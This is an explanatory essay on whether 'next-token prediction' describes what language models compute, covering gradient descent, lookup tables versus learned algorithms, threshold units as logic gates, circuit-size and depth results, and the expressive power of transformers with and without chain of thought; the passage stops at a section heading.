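# Simple training objectives, complex learned algorithms, and the comparison of neural networks with logic circuits

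## The claim and the concepts it needs

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each built on one. Engineers start with a network of adjustable numbers and apply one short rule an enormous number of times: change the numbers slightly so that the word that came next in some human text becomes more probable. No programmer writes the rules the model uses to calculate its probabilities. The resulting model can write working software and solve hard problems in mathematics, and people disagree about how to describe it. Some say it is just predicting the next word. Others reply that "predicting the next word" describes how engineers trained the model but doesn't settle what the model now does.

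Shanahan (2022) states the first position carefully in *Talking About Large Language Models*. Given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model will probably return "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan argues that, in an important sense, the user has asked which words are most likely to follow that sequence, given the statistics of a vast body of public text, rather than who walked on the Moon. He allows that the network might contain intricate mechanisms, but he objects to words like "knows" and "believes" because he thinks no mechanism inside the bare model could by itself be sensitive to whether a sentence is true.

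Popular versions of the claim are blunter. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic in June 2025 that models write by making "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". The journalist Kelsey Piper quotes the line in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) and calls it misinformation, largely because prediction is only the first stage of training. One of her readers replied that every model is still a next-token predictor at every stage of production. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), argues that prediction shaped the model but isn't what happens inside it. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) uses the term "Justaism" for dismissing models as "just" something simple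 without specifying what they lack. *Against LLM reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that training on prediction profoundly shapes a model's output, but that nobody knows whether prediction is how the model functions.

Some of this is a disagreement about what "understand" means, but research can investigate a narrower question. Can such a short rule produce a complicated step-by-step procedure inside the network, and if so, how much can we learn about the procedure from the rule?

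### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the total (a common choice turns negative numbers into zero) and passes the outcome to the next layer. Because each unit does so little, people often compare it with a logic gate in a computer chip. Engineers choose the wiring, called the architecture, while training sets the weights, which start out as random numbers. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the whole network as a complex transformation from input to output, determined by the architecture and the weights. In 2022, Shanahan wrote that the leading models had hundreds of billions of weights.

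The training objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve, and the loss is a number that measures how badly the network is doing on it. Gradient descent lowers the loss by working out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moving every weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

The smallest possible case fits on paper. Take a network with one weight, *w*, which multiplies the input. The training data hold a single example, in which the input is 2 and the correct output is 6. The network returns 2*w*, and the loss is the square of the error:

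loss = (2*w* − 6)²

The slope of this loss is 8*w* − 24. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a step size and subtracts the result from the current weight. If the weight starts at *w* = 1, the slope is −16, so a step size of 0.1 gives a new weight of 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6. Each later step repeats this calculation from the new weight.

| Step | *w* | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 | −16 |
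| 1 | 2.6 | 0.64 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 0.0256 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 2.984 | 0.001 | −0.128 |

Each step removes four fifths of the remaining distance to 3, where the loss is zero. The procedure approaches 3 without being given that value, but its success depends on the settings. With a step size of 0.25, the weight jumps from 1 to 5 and back indefinitely.

Training a large network works the same way, but with billions of slopes at once. The computer calculates them at each step from a small random batch of examples, hence the name "stochastic gradient descent". The loss in the toy case has a single lowest point, where any sensible downhill walk ends, but the loss of a large network doesn't have this simple shape, and nothing guarantees in advance that the walk will end at a good solution.

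### The loss for predicting text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words and parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The training loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the training text contains "27 + 15 = 42", and for simplicity that "42" is one token. If a network gives "42" a probability of 0.01, its loss on that token is 4.61 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The loss falls to 1.39 at a probability of 0.25, 0.69 at 0.5, and 0.01 at 0.99. Confident mistakes therefore produce a large loss, and each doubling of the probability on the correct token reduces the loss by the same 0.69.

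The logarithm also turns products into sums. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so adding up the token losses gives the loss for the whole passage. This is why Millière and Buckner can describe the same objective as learning a probability distribution over sequences of text, which sounds more ambitious than guessing the next word. The LessWrong post *Next token prediction is a misleading term* points out that the network's calculations on each token feed into the predictions of many later tokens. Training adjusts all of these calculations together, so it also favours those that only become useful much later in the text.

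To produce text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

### What the same loss leaves open

The formula −ln *p* depends only on the probability *p*, not on how the network computed it. Much of the confusion in the dispute comes from failing to distinguish the objective, the procedure used to optimize it, and what the network learns as a result.

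Addition illustrates the difference. Suppose engineers train networks to add two whole numbers between 0 and 99, using 5,000 of the 10,000 possible pairs. The objective is to give high probability to the correct sum. The training procedure is gradient descent, including its step size, starting weights and order of examples. Suppose this training produces two networks. One contains a lookup table of the 5,000 sums. The other contains the carrying procedure that children learn at school. For 27 + 15, this means adding 7 and 5 to get 12, writing the 2, carrying the 1, and then adding 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 4.

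Both networks answer every training pair correctly, so they have the same loss if they are equally confident. The table has no entries for the other 5,000 pairs, but carrying still works on them. The two networks therefore have different input-output functions (the complete pairing of inputs with outputs), even though they agree on every input used to compute the loss.

The learned algorithm is the step-by-step procedure by which the trained network turns its input into its output, and it is distinct from the function the network computes. A table extended to all 10,000 pairs would compute the same function as carrying does over that range, but by a different procedure. The two can be told apart by size, because a table for ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰ entries, whereas carrying needs only more rounds of the same few steps. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a conversational version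 of such a table, a machine that looks up its reply in a database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally such machines because, although they memorise some training text word for word, they also produce text that is not in their training data.

The table and the school method of carrying are the two ends of a range. Between them, a network might use a heuristic, a rule that gives the right answer for only some inputs. For example, adding the tens and the units separately and forgetting to carry gets 55 per cent of the pairs right. The network might also interpolate, or fill a gap from nearby examples. If 34 + 27 is missing but the network has stored 60 for 33 + 27 and 62 for 35 + 27, it can take the value halfway between them and get the correct answer, 61, without carrying. Right answers on new pairs therefore show that the network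 has more than a table, but not that it uses the school method. Longer numbers are a harder test because they have no close neighbours in the training data. Millière and Buckner describe more sophisticated sceptics, who hold that language models succeed mostly near their training examples and fail to generalise reliably away from them.

Instead of testing a network from outside, researchers can examine its internal states. Millière and Buckner treat an algorithm as an abstract specification of representations and procedures, which quite different mechanisms can carry out. Roughly, part of a network implements an algorithm when its internal states match the algorithm's variables, and when changing one of those states has the effect it would have in the algorithm. For 27 + 15, the variable to look for is the carried 1. If a researcher finds the internal quantity that represents it and forces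 it to 0, the network's answer should change from 42 to 32. The lookup table has no such quantity. According to Millière and Buckner, researchers who study real networks typically find an approximate match, or a collection of heuristics that no single algorithm describes.

### The second stage of training

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict human text, produces what is called a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In her piece for The Argument, Piper describes running an old base model, GPT-2, on her laptop and typing in "who was the president in 1880". It continued the sentence with invented political history. Comparing GPT-2 with a current assistant overstates what later training contributes, because GPT-2 is also, as Piper says, a very weak model by today's standards.

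Engineers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further. They usually begin with example conversations. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a whole answer, the answer receives a score, and gradient descent changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The scores can come from human rankings of answers or, where a task allows it, from a program that checks the result. If the program checks nothing else, any answer to "27 + 15" that ends in 42 gets the full score, whatever steps the model wrote.

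After this stage the model still returns a probability for each possible next token and still writes one token at a time. But those probabilities no longer estimate how a human text would continue, so "predictor" describes the model less literally. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) gives this change of target as one reason to say that the model has acquired a new function, while Shanahan holds that his point survives such fine-tuning. The disagreement has limited bearing on the question about algorithms, because "make high-scoring answers more probable" is also a simple objective, and its loss likewise does not depend on the procedure the model uses to produce its answers.

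### The argument in five claims

Shanahan sketches an argument that he then resists. Neural networks can approximate any computable function, so with enough weights, data and computing power, gradient descent may discover mechanisms that deserve a higher-level description, provided that those mechanisms are the best way to predict. In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion. The premises overlap. For example, finding the carrying procedure in a trained network would show both that networks can implement it and that gradient descent can find it. But it would show this only for carrying in that network. For other algorithms and larger networks, each premise needs its own support, and any one could be false even if the others are true.

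1. **Neural networks can compute complex functions.** This could fail for a particular task, whatever researchers have found elsewhere, because a network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of steps in a row and the task may need more.
2. **The training objective rewards complex algorithms.** This could fail if a cruder method already achieves nearly all of the possible reduction in loss, say because the same few sums keep recurring in the text; any carrying that appeared would then be a by-product of training.
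3. **Gradient descent can find the required weights.** This could fail if small downhill steps from a random start end at the lookup table, even though weights for carrying exist and would give a lower loss.
4. **Researchers have seen such algorithms in trained networks.** This could fail even if the algorithms are there, because nobody may be able to pick them out among billions of weights, or because researchers may mistake a bundle of heuristics for one procedure.
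5. **So the training rule does not describe the learned algorithm.** This could fail for chat models, with all the premises true of some networks, if the known examples came only from small networks trained on sums and the chat models relied on something much closer to a table.

The conclusion is also easy to overstate. Millière and Buckner call the inference from "trained to predict tokens" to "does nothing but predict tokens" the "redescription fallacy", but one can reject that inference and still think the training rule explains a great deal. If training lowers the loss on sums, the network will probably add correctly on pairs like those it trained on, though this leaves open whether it carries digits.

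## What networks of simple units can compute: the comparison with logic gates

The first premise, that neural networks can compute complex functions, goes back to McCulloch and Pitts (1943). *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* starts from the observation that a nerve cell either fires or stays silent, much as a proposition is either true or false. It then sets out to describe whole nets of such cells using logic.

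McCulloch and Pitts's idealised neuron works in time steps. It fires if enough of its excitatory inputs and none of its inhibitory inputs fired one step earlier. They used such neurons to design nets, including one that reproduces an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin briefly but cold if it stays there longer. The neuron for "hot" fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. They proved that every net without loops computes a formula made of "and", "or", "not" and time delays. They also proved that a net exists for every such formula that is false when all of its inputs are false. This condition is needed because a neuron fires only if other neurons excite it, so a neuron in the net cannot fire if none of the inputs fired.

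### Gates built from threshold units

The modern threshold unit removes the proviso by adding a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs. It outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. With both weights set to −2 and a constant of 3, a unit with two inputs *x* and *y* computes NAND ("not and"), which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. With other weights and constants, the same unit can compute AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, or OR, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. This table gives the total and the output for every pair of inputs.

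| *x*, *y* | NAND: 3 − 2*x* − 2*y* | AND: 2*x* + 2*y* − 3 | OR: 2*x* + 2*y* − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 3 → 1 | −3 → 0 | −1 → 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 → 1 | −1 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 → 1 | −1 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| 1, 1 | −1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 3 → 1 |

No choice of numbers makes a single unit compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The university lecture notes *Limitations & Breakthroughs* prove this with four inequalities. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the constant *b*. Then the unit has to satisfy all of these:

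- inputs 0, 0 give 0, so *b* ≤ 0
- inputs 0, 1 give 1, so *w*₂ + *b* > 0
- inputs 1, 0 give 1, so *w*₁ + *b* > 0
- inputs 1, 1 give 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0

Adding the two middle lines gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Since *b* is zero or negative, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* is at least as large and so also above zero, which contradicts the last line. Geometrically, the four input pairs are the corners of a square, and a threshold unit outputs 1 on one side of a straight line. The two corners where XOR is 1 are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two.

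Minsky and Papert (1969) studied the limits of "perceptrons", devices that decide by adding up evidence from many small tests. Their XOR theorem helped bring on the first "AI winter" of the 1970s, according to *Perceptrons* (2024), a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame. Researchers already knew that several layers of units could compute XOR, but not how to train them.

Three units are enough. One computes OR, another computes NAND, and a third computes the AND of those two outputs.

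| *x*, *y* | OR | NAND | Total in the last unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A few more units can perform the carrying procedure from the previous section in binary. Each column of the sum has three bits to add, one from each number and one carried in from the right. The carry out is 1 when at least two of the three are 1, which a single threshold unit computes with weights 2, 2, 2 and constant −3. The digit to write down is 1 when the number of 1s is odd, which a second unit computes from the same three bits (weights 1, 1, 1) and the new carry (weight −2), with constant −0.5. Each column needs two units, so ten units can add any two five-bit numbers. For example, 27 is 11011 in binary and 15 is 01111. Working from the right, the columns add up to 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, so the units output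 the digits 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and carry a 1 each time. With the last carry in front, the answer is 101010, or 42.

### Any function, at a price

NAND gates are enough to build every other logic gate. Feeding the same signal into both inputs of a NAND reverses it, which gives NOT. Adding a NOT after a NAND gives AND, and putting a NOT on each input of a NAND gives OR. Destroy All Software, a site of programming tutorials, builds a four-bit adder using only NAND gates.

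AND, OR and NOT gates can in turn be combined to compute any function from bits to a single bit. The circuit can be built from the function's truth table, which lists the output for every possible input. Each row whose output is 1 gets an AND that outputs 1 only for that input, with a NOT on every bit that should be 0. An OR then combines the outputs of these ANDs. For the function "an odd number of the three bits are 1", the rows with output 1 are 001, 010, 100 and 111, so the circuit has four ANDs and one OR.

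A NAND gate performs a very simple operation, yet gates like it make up processors that run chess engines and weather forecasts. One threshold unit can do whatever a NAND gate does. So the simplicity of the unit ("it only multiplies and adds") doesn't limit what a network of units can compute, and it is a mistake to conclude that a network must be simple because its units are.

This conclusion is also easy to reach. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in a textbook passage quoted by the blogger cleardusk (2015), finds it reassuring but also disappointing, because it makes the unit look like "merely a new type of NAND gate". The row-by-row recipe proves that a circuit exists for every function by building a lookup table out of gates, which nobody would call an algorithm.

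The recipe produces large circuits. A truth table for *n* bits has 2ⁿ rows, and each row can hold a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) different functions: 16 for two bits, 256 for three, and more than four billion for five. Claude Shannon showed in *The Synthesis of Two-Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) that almost all of them need about 2ⁿ/*n* components, because there are too few smaller circuits to compute most of the functions. His components were relay contacts, but the same counting argument applies to gates.

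In a circuit of *s* NAND gates with *n* input bits, each gate takes its two inputs from the input bits and the other gates. This allows at most (*n* + *s*)² choices per gate, so there are at most (*n* + *s*)^(2*s*) circuits. For 20 bits and 20,000 gates, there are fewer than 2^572,000 circuits but 2^1,048,576 functions, so all but a tiny fraction of the functions need more than 20,000 gates. Adding two ten-bit numbers, which also has 20 input bits, takes 20 threshold units or about 90 NAND gates.

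The counting limit also applies to networks with adjustable weights. A network with fixed wiring and *N* weights of 32 bits each has at most 2^(32*N) possible settings, so it can compute at most that many functions. A network that can be set to compute any function of 50 bits, about seven characters of plain text, would need at least 35 trillion weights.

Shanahan's sketch of the argument began from the statement that neural networks can approximate any computable function. The usual support for this is the universal approximation theorem, which applies to networks with graded inputs and outputs. George Cybenko published a proof in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, states the theorem carefully. For any continuous function *f*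 (one without sudden jumps) on a bounded range of inputs, and any permitted error ε above zero, there is a network with a single layer of units between input and output whose result *g*(*x*) satisfies |*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| < ε for every input *x* in that range.

Nielsen builds the network by hand. Each unit's output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, but a very large weight makes the rise so steep that it is practically a step. With weight 1,000 and constant −200, the step comes at *x* = 0.2. Subtracting the output of a second unit, whose step is at 0.4, leaves a block between 0.2 and 0.4. Enough of these blocks side by side, each as high as *f* at that point, approximate the function. Nielsen says that this amounts to a lookup table.

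The construction needs far more blocks as the number of inputs grows. If *f* rises or falls no faster than its input, about 50 blocks keep the error near 0.01 for one input. Ten inputs require a ten-dimensional grid of 50¹⁰ blocks, or about 10¹⁷. Many functions have much smaller networks, but the theorem doesn't identify those functions or show how to find the networks. Nielsen points out that knowing some network translates Chinese into English doesn't give anybody a method for constructing it, and that universality results for Boolean circuits have the same limitation.

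### What a network of reasonable size can compute

One threshold unit can replace one NAND gate, so a circuit of *s* NAND gates becomes a network of *s* units with the same wiring. Units in current networks have graded outputs, but they can also compute NAND. If the inputs *x* and *y* are bits, the common unit that turns negative totals into zero computes AND exactly, as max(0, *x* + *y* − 1), and the next layer can subtract that from 1 to get NAND.

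A circuit can carry out any program that finishes in reasonable time, provided the input length is fixed. If the program runs for *T* steps on a simple computer, the circuit needs one layer of gates for each step, and each layer computes the contents of the memory from the layer before. The circuit then has roughly *T*² gates. So if an algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows like *n*² or *n*³ rather than like 2ⁿ, a network of polynomial size computes the same function for inputs of length *n*. Examples include sorting a list, multiplying long numbers, finding the shortest route on a map and checking a formal proof. Because this result limits the size of the network, it distinguishes adding by carrying from looking up the answer in a table of sums, which universal approximation does not.

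Shannon's count shows that most functions can't be computed by a small network, so the ones people want to compute must be unusual. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) argues from physics that functions of practical interest tend to be symmetric (a cat is still a cat a few pixels to the left), local (nearby things interact most) and compositional (big things consist of smaller things), and that these properties let a network compute them with exponentially fewer parameters than a generic function would need. This is plausible for photographs. It is harder to say whether the continuation of a legal argument has comparable structure, and a theorem about physical data doesn't settle that.

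In his 2015 guest blog post *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever uses the comparison with circuits to argue that deeper networks can run algorithms with more steps. A single neuron can compute the AND or OR of its inputs. Any algorithm can be turned into a circuit with one layer for each time step, and, he writes, "neural networks are circuits as well". He says that conventional statistical models learn simple patterns or clusters, while deep networks learn a computation.

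Sutskever says that everything is possible with exponential resources, so what they make possible will never matter. He uses the brain to argue that networks need not be that large. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so it fires at most about ten times in a tenth of a second, which is long enough for a person to recognise a face. A large ten-layer network should therefore be able to do the same if its connections are set correctly, and it won't have to be exponentially large because the brain isn't. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview recorded before the pandemic, he recalled reaching this view around 2010, when James Martens trained a ten-layer network from scratch.

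The argument depends mostly on its comparison with the brain, which is also its weaker half. The comparison assumes that one firing of a real neuron achieves no more than one artificial layer does. Sutskever admits that real neurons may be much more powerful than that, and he calls the claim a plausible hypothesis rather than a scientific fact. The comparison also covers only what people can do in about a tenth of a second, which excludes tasks such as writing a proof. He also concedes that one can't tell in advance whether a deep network will solve a given problem, except by comparing it with similar problems that such networks already solve.

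### Depth

Sutskever equates layers with steps, which raises the question of whether depth matters or whether a wide enough shallow network would do. The standard test case is parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd. XOR computes parity for two bits. For *n* bits, *n* − 1 XORs are enough, and they take about log₂ *n* rounds if each round combines the previous results in pairs.

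A shallow circuit needs many gates to compute parity. The row-by-row recipe uses one layer of ANDs followed by an OR, with one AND for each input that has odd parity. Half of all inputs do, so 20 bits require 524,288 ANDs. *Representing Functions with Deep Circuits* (McAllester, 2020) cites Johan Håstad's 1987 proof that Boolean circuits of any bounded depth need exponential size for parity, even when each AND or OR can take any number of inputs.

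The intuition behind the proof is that a single input can determine the output of these gates. Any 0 input makes an AND gate output 0, and any 1 input makes an OR gate output 1. Fixing a random selection of the input bits therefore fixes the outputs of most gates in a small, shallow circuit. What remains is too simple to compute the parity of the remaining bits, which still changes whenever any one of them is flipped.

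Threshold units make the same problem easy, because they can count. Give the first layer *n* units, all connected to every input bit with weight 1, and let unit *k* have the constant 0.5 − *k*, so that it outputs 1 when at least *k* of the bits are 1. If three bits are 1, exactly the first three units respond. The output unit adds them with alternating weights +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, plus a constant of −0.5. The total is 0.5 when the number of 1s is odd and −0.5 when it is even. That is 21 units for 20 bits. (Getting gradient descent to find such weights turns out to be much harder than writing them down.)

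The comparison with AND and OR gates understates what the units can compute. Sutskever gives the example of a network with two hidden layers and a modest number of units, which can sort *N* numbers of *N* bits each. A Boolean circuit of the same depth would have to be gigantic to do this. He found the result hard to believe, so he trained a small network to sort ten six-bit numbers, and it learned to do it easily.

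Even for graded units, some functions need depth. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, constructed a family of classification problems, one for each whole number *k*. A network with 2*k* layers of two units each makes no errors on problem *k*, whereas shallow networks misclassify at least a sixth of the points unless they have exponentially many units. The deep network repeats an operation that two units can compute, 2·max(0, *x*) − 4·max(0, *x* − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to ½ and then falls back down. Each time the operation is applied to its own output, the resulting zigzag has twice as many teeth. Applying it 20 times takes 40 units and gives a line with 2²⁰ straight pieces, over a million. A single layer of *m* such units can produce at most *m* + 1 pieces, because each unit adds one bend.

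*The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2016) describes a function of *d* inputs that a small three-layer network can express but that no two-layer network can approximate well unless its width is exponential in *d*. Mathematicians chose this function and the previous example to be hard for shallow networks, so they are weak evidence about ordinary tasks. Multiplication is less contrived, and *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* includes a proof that multiplying *n* numbers within a single hidden layer takes 2ⁿ units, whereas multiplying them in pairs over several layers takes a number roughly proportional to *n*. Researchers have spent years trying and failing to match deep networks with carefully tuned shallow models, but no theorem explains the failure, and the course notes *Foundations of Deep Learning* still describe a full explanation of why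 depth helps in practice as elusive.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which processes all the input tokens at once through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of the information at earlier positions. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers regardless of the prompt's length. The computation that produces one token therefore has a fixed depth, so the question about shallow circuits also applies to language models.

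William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a single pass through a transformer can compute only functions in the class TC⁰. Circuits of AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates can compute these functions with a constant number of layers and a number of gates that grows polynomially with the length of the input. The proof assumes that the transformer's number of layers and weights stays the same as the input gets longer. It also assumes that, for an input of *n* tokens, the numbers inside the network have about log *n* bits of precision, which is enough to identify any one position in the text. If precision were unlimited, a single number could store the whole input, and the bound would no longer hold.

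TC⁰ contains parity, sorting, and the addition, multiplication and division of long numbers. A wider circuit can work out all the carries at once, so addition doesn't need a layer for every column.

Long chains of steps, where each step depends on the one before, seem to lie outside TC⁰. An example is tracking five different balls, each under its own cup, through a list of *n* swaps ("first and fourth, second and fifth") to find where every ball ends up. Following the list one swap at a time takes *n* steps. Working out the combined effect of each pair of swaps, then of each pair of pairs, and so on, requires less depth and handles 1,000 swaps in ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, so for long enough lists this method needs more layers than a network of fixed depth has. Nobody knows a TC⁰ circuit for this problem, and most complexity theorists believe that none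 exists, though they haven't proved it.

The theorem concerns what happens as the list of swaps grows while the network stays the same, so we can conclude little from it about any particular length. A transformer with enough layers can follow twenty swaps in one pass, and perhaps several thousand.

Letting a transformer produce intermediate tokens before it answers, a practice known as chain of thought, changes what it can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal studied this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). Each new token joins the input, so the next pass can continue from the result of the last one. In the cups example, the model writes down the arrangement after each swap, so each pass only has to carry out one swap.

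Their general construction simulates a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, which moves a head along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token records one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. Attention retrieves the symbol now under the head from the most recent token that wrote to that position on the tape. A transformer can therefore carry out *t* steps of the machine by writing about *t* tokens. If the number of tokens may grow polynomially with the length of the input, such transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. They can't solve more because generating each token takes only polynomial time.

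This theorem has its own assumptions. The precision is again about log *n* bits. Attention averages equally over the positions that match best, whereas in practice it spreads smoothly over all of them, and the construction slightly alters the step that rescales the numbers between layers. The simulation also needs enough tokens, on the order of a million for a million steps of calculation. Merrill and Sabharwal chose the weights themselves, so they proved that suitable weights exist but not that training on text would ever produce them.

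Together, the two theorems show that whether premise 1 holds depends on how one runs the model. A transformer may be unable to do a task in a single pass but able to do it with the same weights if it can write out intermediate steps. Vague claims about what networks can compute in principle hide this difference.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A wire in a Boolean circuit carries 0 or 1, while a unit in a trained network passes on numbers like 0.37. These graded values can carry more information, as the sorting example suggests, and they also make training possible. Raising the constant of the NAND unit from 3 to 3.1 doesn't change any of its four outputs, so the slope is zero and gradient descent can't adjust the constant. In a graded unit, a small change in a weight changes the output slightly. Researchers have since found ways to train logic gates too, by making them graded during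 training. But graded signals also make a network harder to read than a circuit diagram, because a unit doesn't have to represent the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

Every gate in this section was also designed by hand, with values such as −2, −2 and 3 chosen to produce NAND. McCulloch and Pitts assumed that the structure of the net stays fixed. The lecture notes *Building Logic from Neurons* call this the main limitation of their networks, since all the connections are hardwired and there is no mechanism for learning. Guerzhoy (2016), in *Overview*, a set of course slides taken from Sutskever, compares deep networks with Python. Python can express any computation, but nobody has an algorithm that takes a large set of inputs and outputs and returns the Python program that produced them. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, is easy to fit but too weak. Deep networks are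 interesting because they can express complex computations and are also easy to fit, and the comparison with logic gates covers only the first of these advantages.

A designer also knows what the circuit is for and how it works. Someone studying a trained network starts from its behaviour and has to work backwards. McCulloch and Pitts already saw that this has no unique answer, because any formula that a net can compute can also be computed by indefinitely many nets with different wiring. Addition, for example, can be done with a table of sums or by the school method of carrying. In their closing remarks on psychiatry, McCulloch and Pitts warn that a sample of someone's behaviour doesn't determine the nervous net behind it.

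The last difference is that computer chips have loops. They feed their outputs back into their inputs billions of times a second, so a fixed set of gates can run for as long as the task requires. Loops also reduce the number of units needed for Telgarsky's folding problem. A recurrent network, which feeds its output back into itself, solves problem *k* by running the same three units *k* times. McCulloch and Pitts stated without proof that loops alone let a net compute some but not all of the numbers that a Turing machine can compute, and that a net with a tape to read from and write to can compute all of them. A transformer has no loop inside a single pass. When it writes out its steps, the text serves as the tape, although the model can only add to it.

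## Why a simple objective can reward a complex algorithm

Networks can carry digits, sort lists and follow swapped cups if somebody chooses the weights. Training moves the weights towards such a procedure only if the procedure lowers the loss. The usual argument that it does has three steps:

1. The lowest loss a network can reach depends on the data.
2. Complicated processes produced the data.
3. To predict the data better, a network has to compute more of what those processes compute.

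If this is right, the learned algorithm's complexity comes from the data, so the one-line training rule doesn't have to contain any of it.

The first step is plain mathematics. As Cao and Vempala show in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025), the average loss on a document splits into two parts:

average loss = entropy of the source + divergence of the model from the source

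The entropy is the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows exactly how the text was produced. Training can reduce only the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the network's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise.

The same loss formula, −ln *p*, can reward different algorithms on different text files. If a file records coin flips, its entropy is 0.69 nats per flip, and a network that always gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each has nothing left to learn. If the file repeats "abab" forever, a network can bring the loss almost to zero by predicting the letter that didn't come last. If the file lists sums of two random numbers with their answers, the answers have zero entropy because the two numbers determine them, but a network reaches zero loss on the answers only if it gives the right one for every pair.

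The second step is hard to dispute, since human text includes worked sums, translations, and computer programs with their output. In *Some intuitions about large language models*, Jason Wei describes next-word prediction as "massively multi-task learning". The next word can depend on grammar ("In my free time, I like to"), geography ("The capital of Denmark is") or arithmetic ("3 + 8 + 4 =").

The third step is the weak one. A predictor only has to match the text, and the easiest way to do that may differ from what the writer did. Sometimes predicting the text is harder than writing it. Cao and Vempala give the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Whoever wrote such a line could have picked the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy, but a model that sees the product first has to factor it. Nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers, so beyond some length no practical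 network will get near the minimum possible loss. In other cases predicting the text is easier than writing it, and a crude method is enough.

### The professor and the detective

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question and the professor thinks silently before answering. To predict the answer accurately, a model would have to predict those silent thoughts, including how the professor interprets the question and applies their knowledge. The page concludes that if an AI can predict a physicist's novel answer the first time it appears, it must be able to reason about physics at least as well as that physicist.

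It's hard to deny that a model could do physics if it reliably gave correct answers to new physics questions. But this doesn't show that any training run produces such a model, and a model can lower its loss without learning physics. Suppose a physics professor answers a question with "The field inside the shell is zero, because the contributions cancel." A model that has only learned how physicists talk will give high probabilities to most of these words. It would need physics mainly to predict "zero" and "cancel".

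In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), Sutskever instead uses the example of a detective novel's last page, where the detective is about to name the criminal. He argues that a model that predicts the name well must have understood something significant about the novel. He calls this an intuitive argument, and adds that understanding is a nebulous concept while success at prediction is easy to measure.

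Guessing evenly among ten suspects gives a loss of 2.30 nats, and narrowing the field to two lowers it to 0.69. Following the clues would achieve this, but so might a rule of thumb such as "it was the helpful minor character from chapter two". The reduction of 1.61 nats also occurs only once per book, so over 100,000 tokens it averages 0.000016 nats per token.

Sutskever made a stronger claim in a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He said that text is a "projection of the world" and that a network that predicts it accurately learns a representation of the process that produced it. His evidence is real but modest. An earlier OpenAI network, trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, contained a unit that tracked the sentiment of the review. Sentiment affects many words in a review, so tracking it lowers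 the loss far more often than identifying a murderer does.

### What three-digit addition is worth

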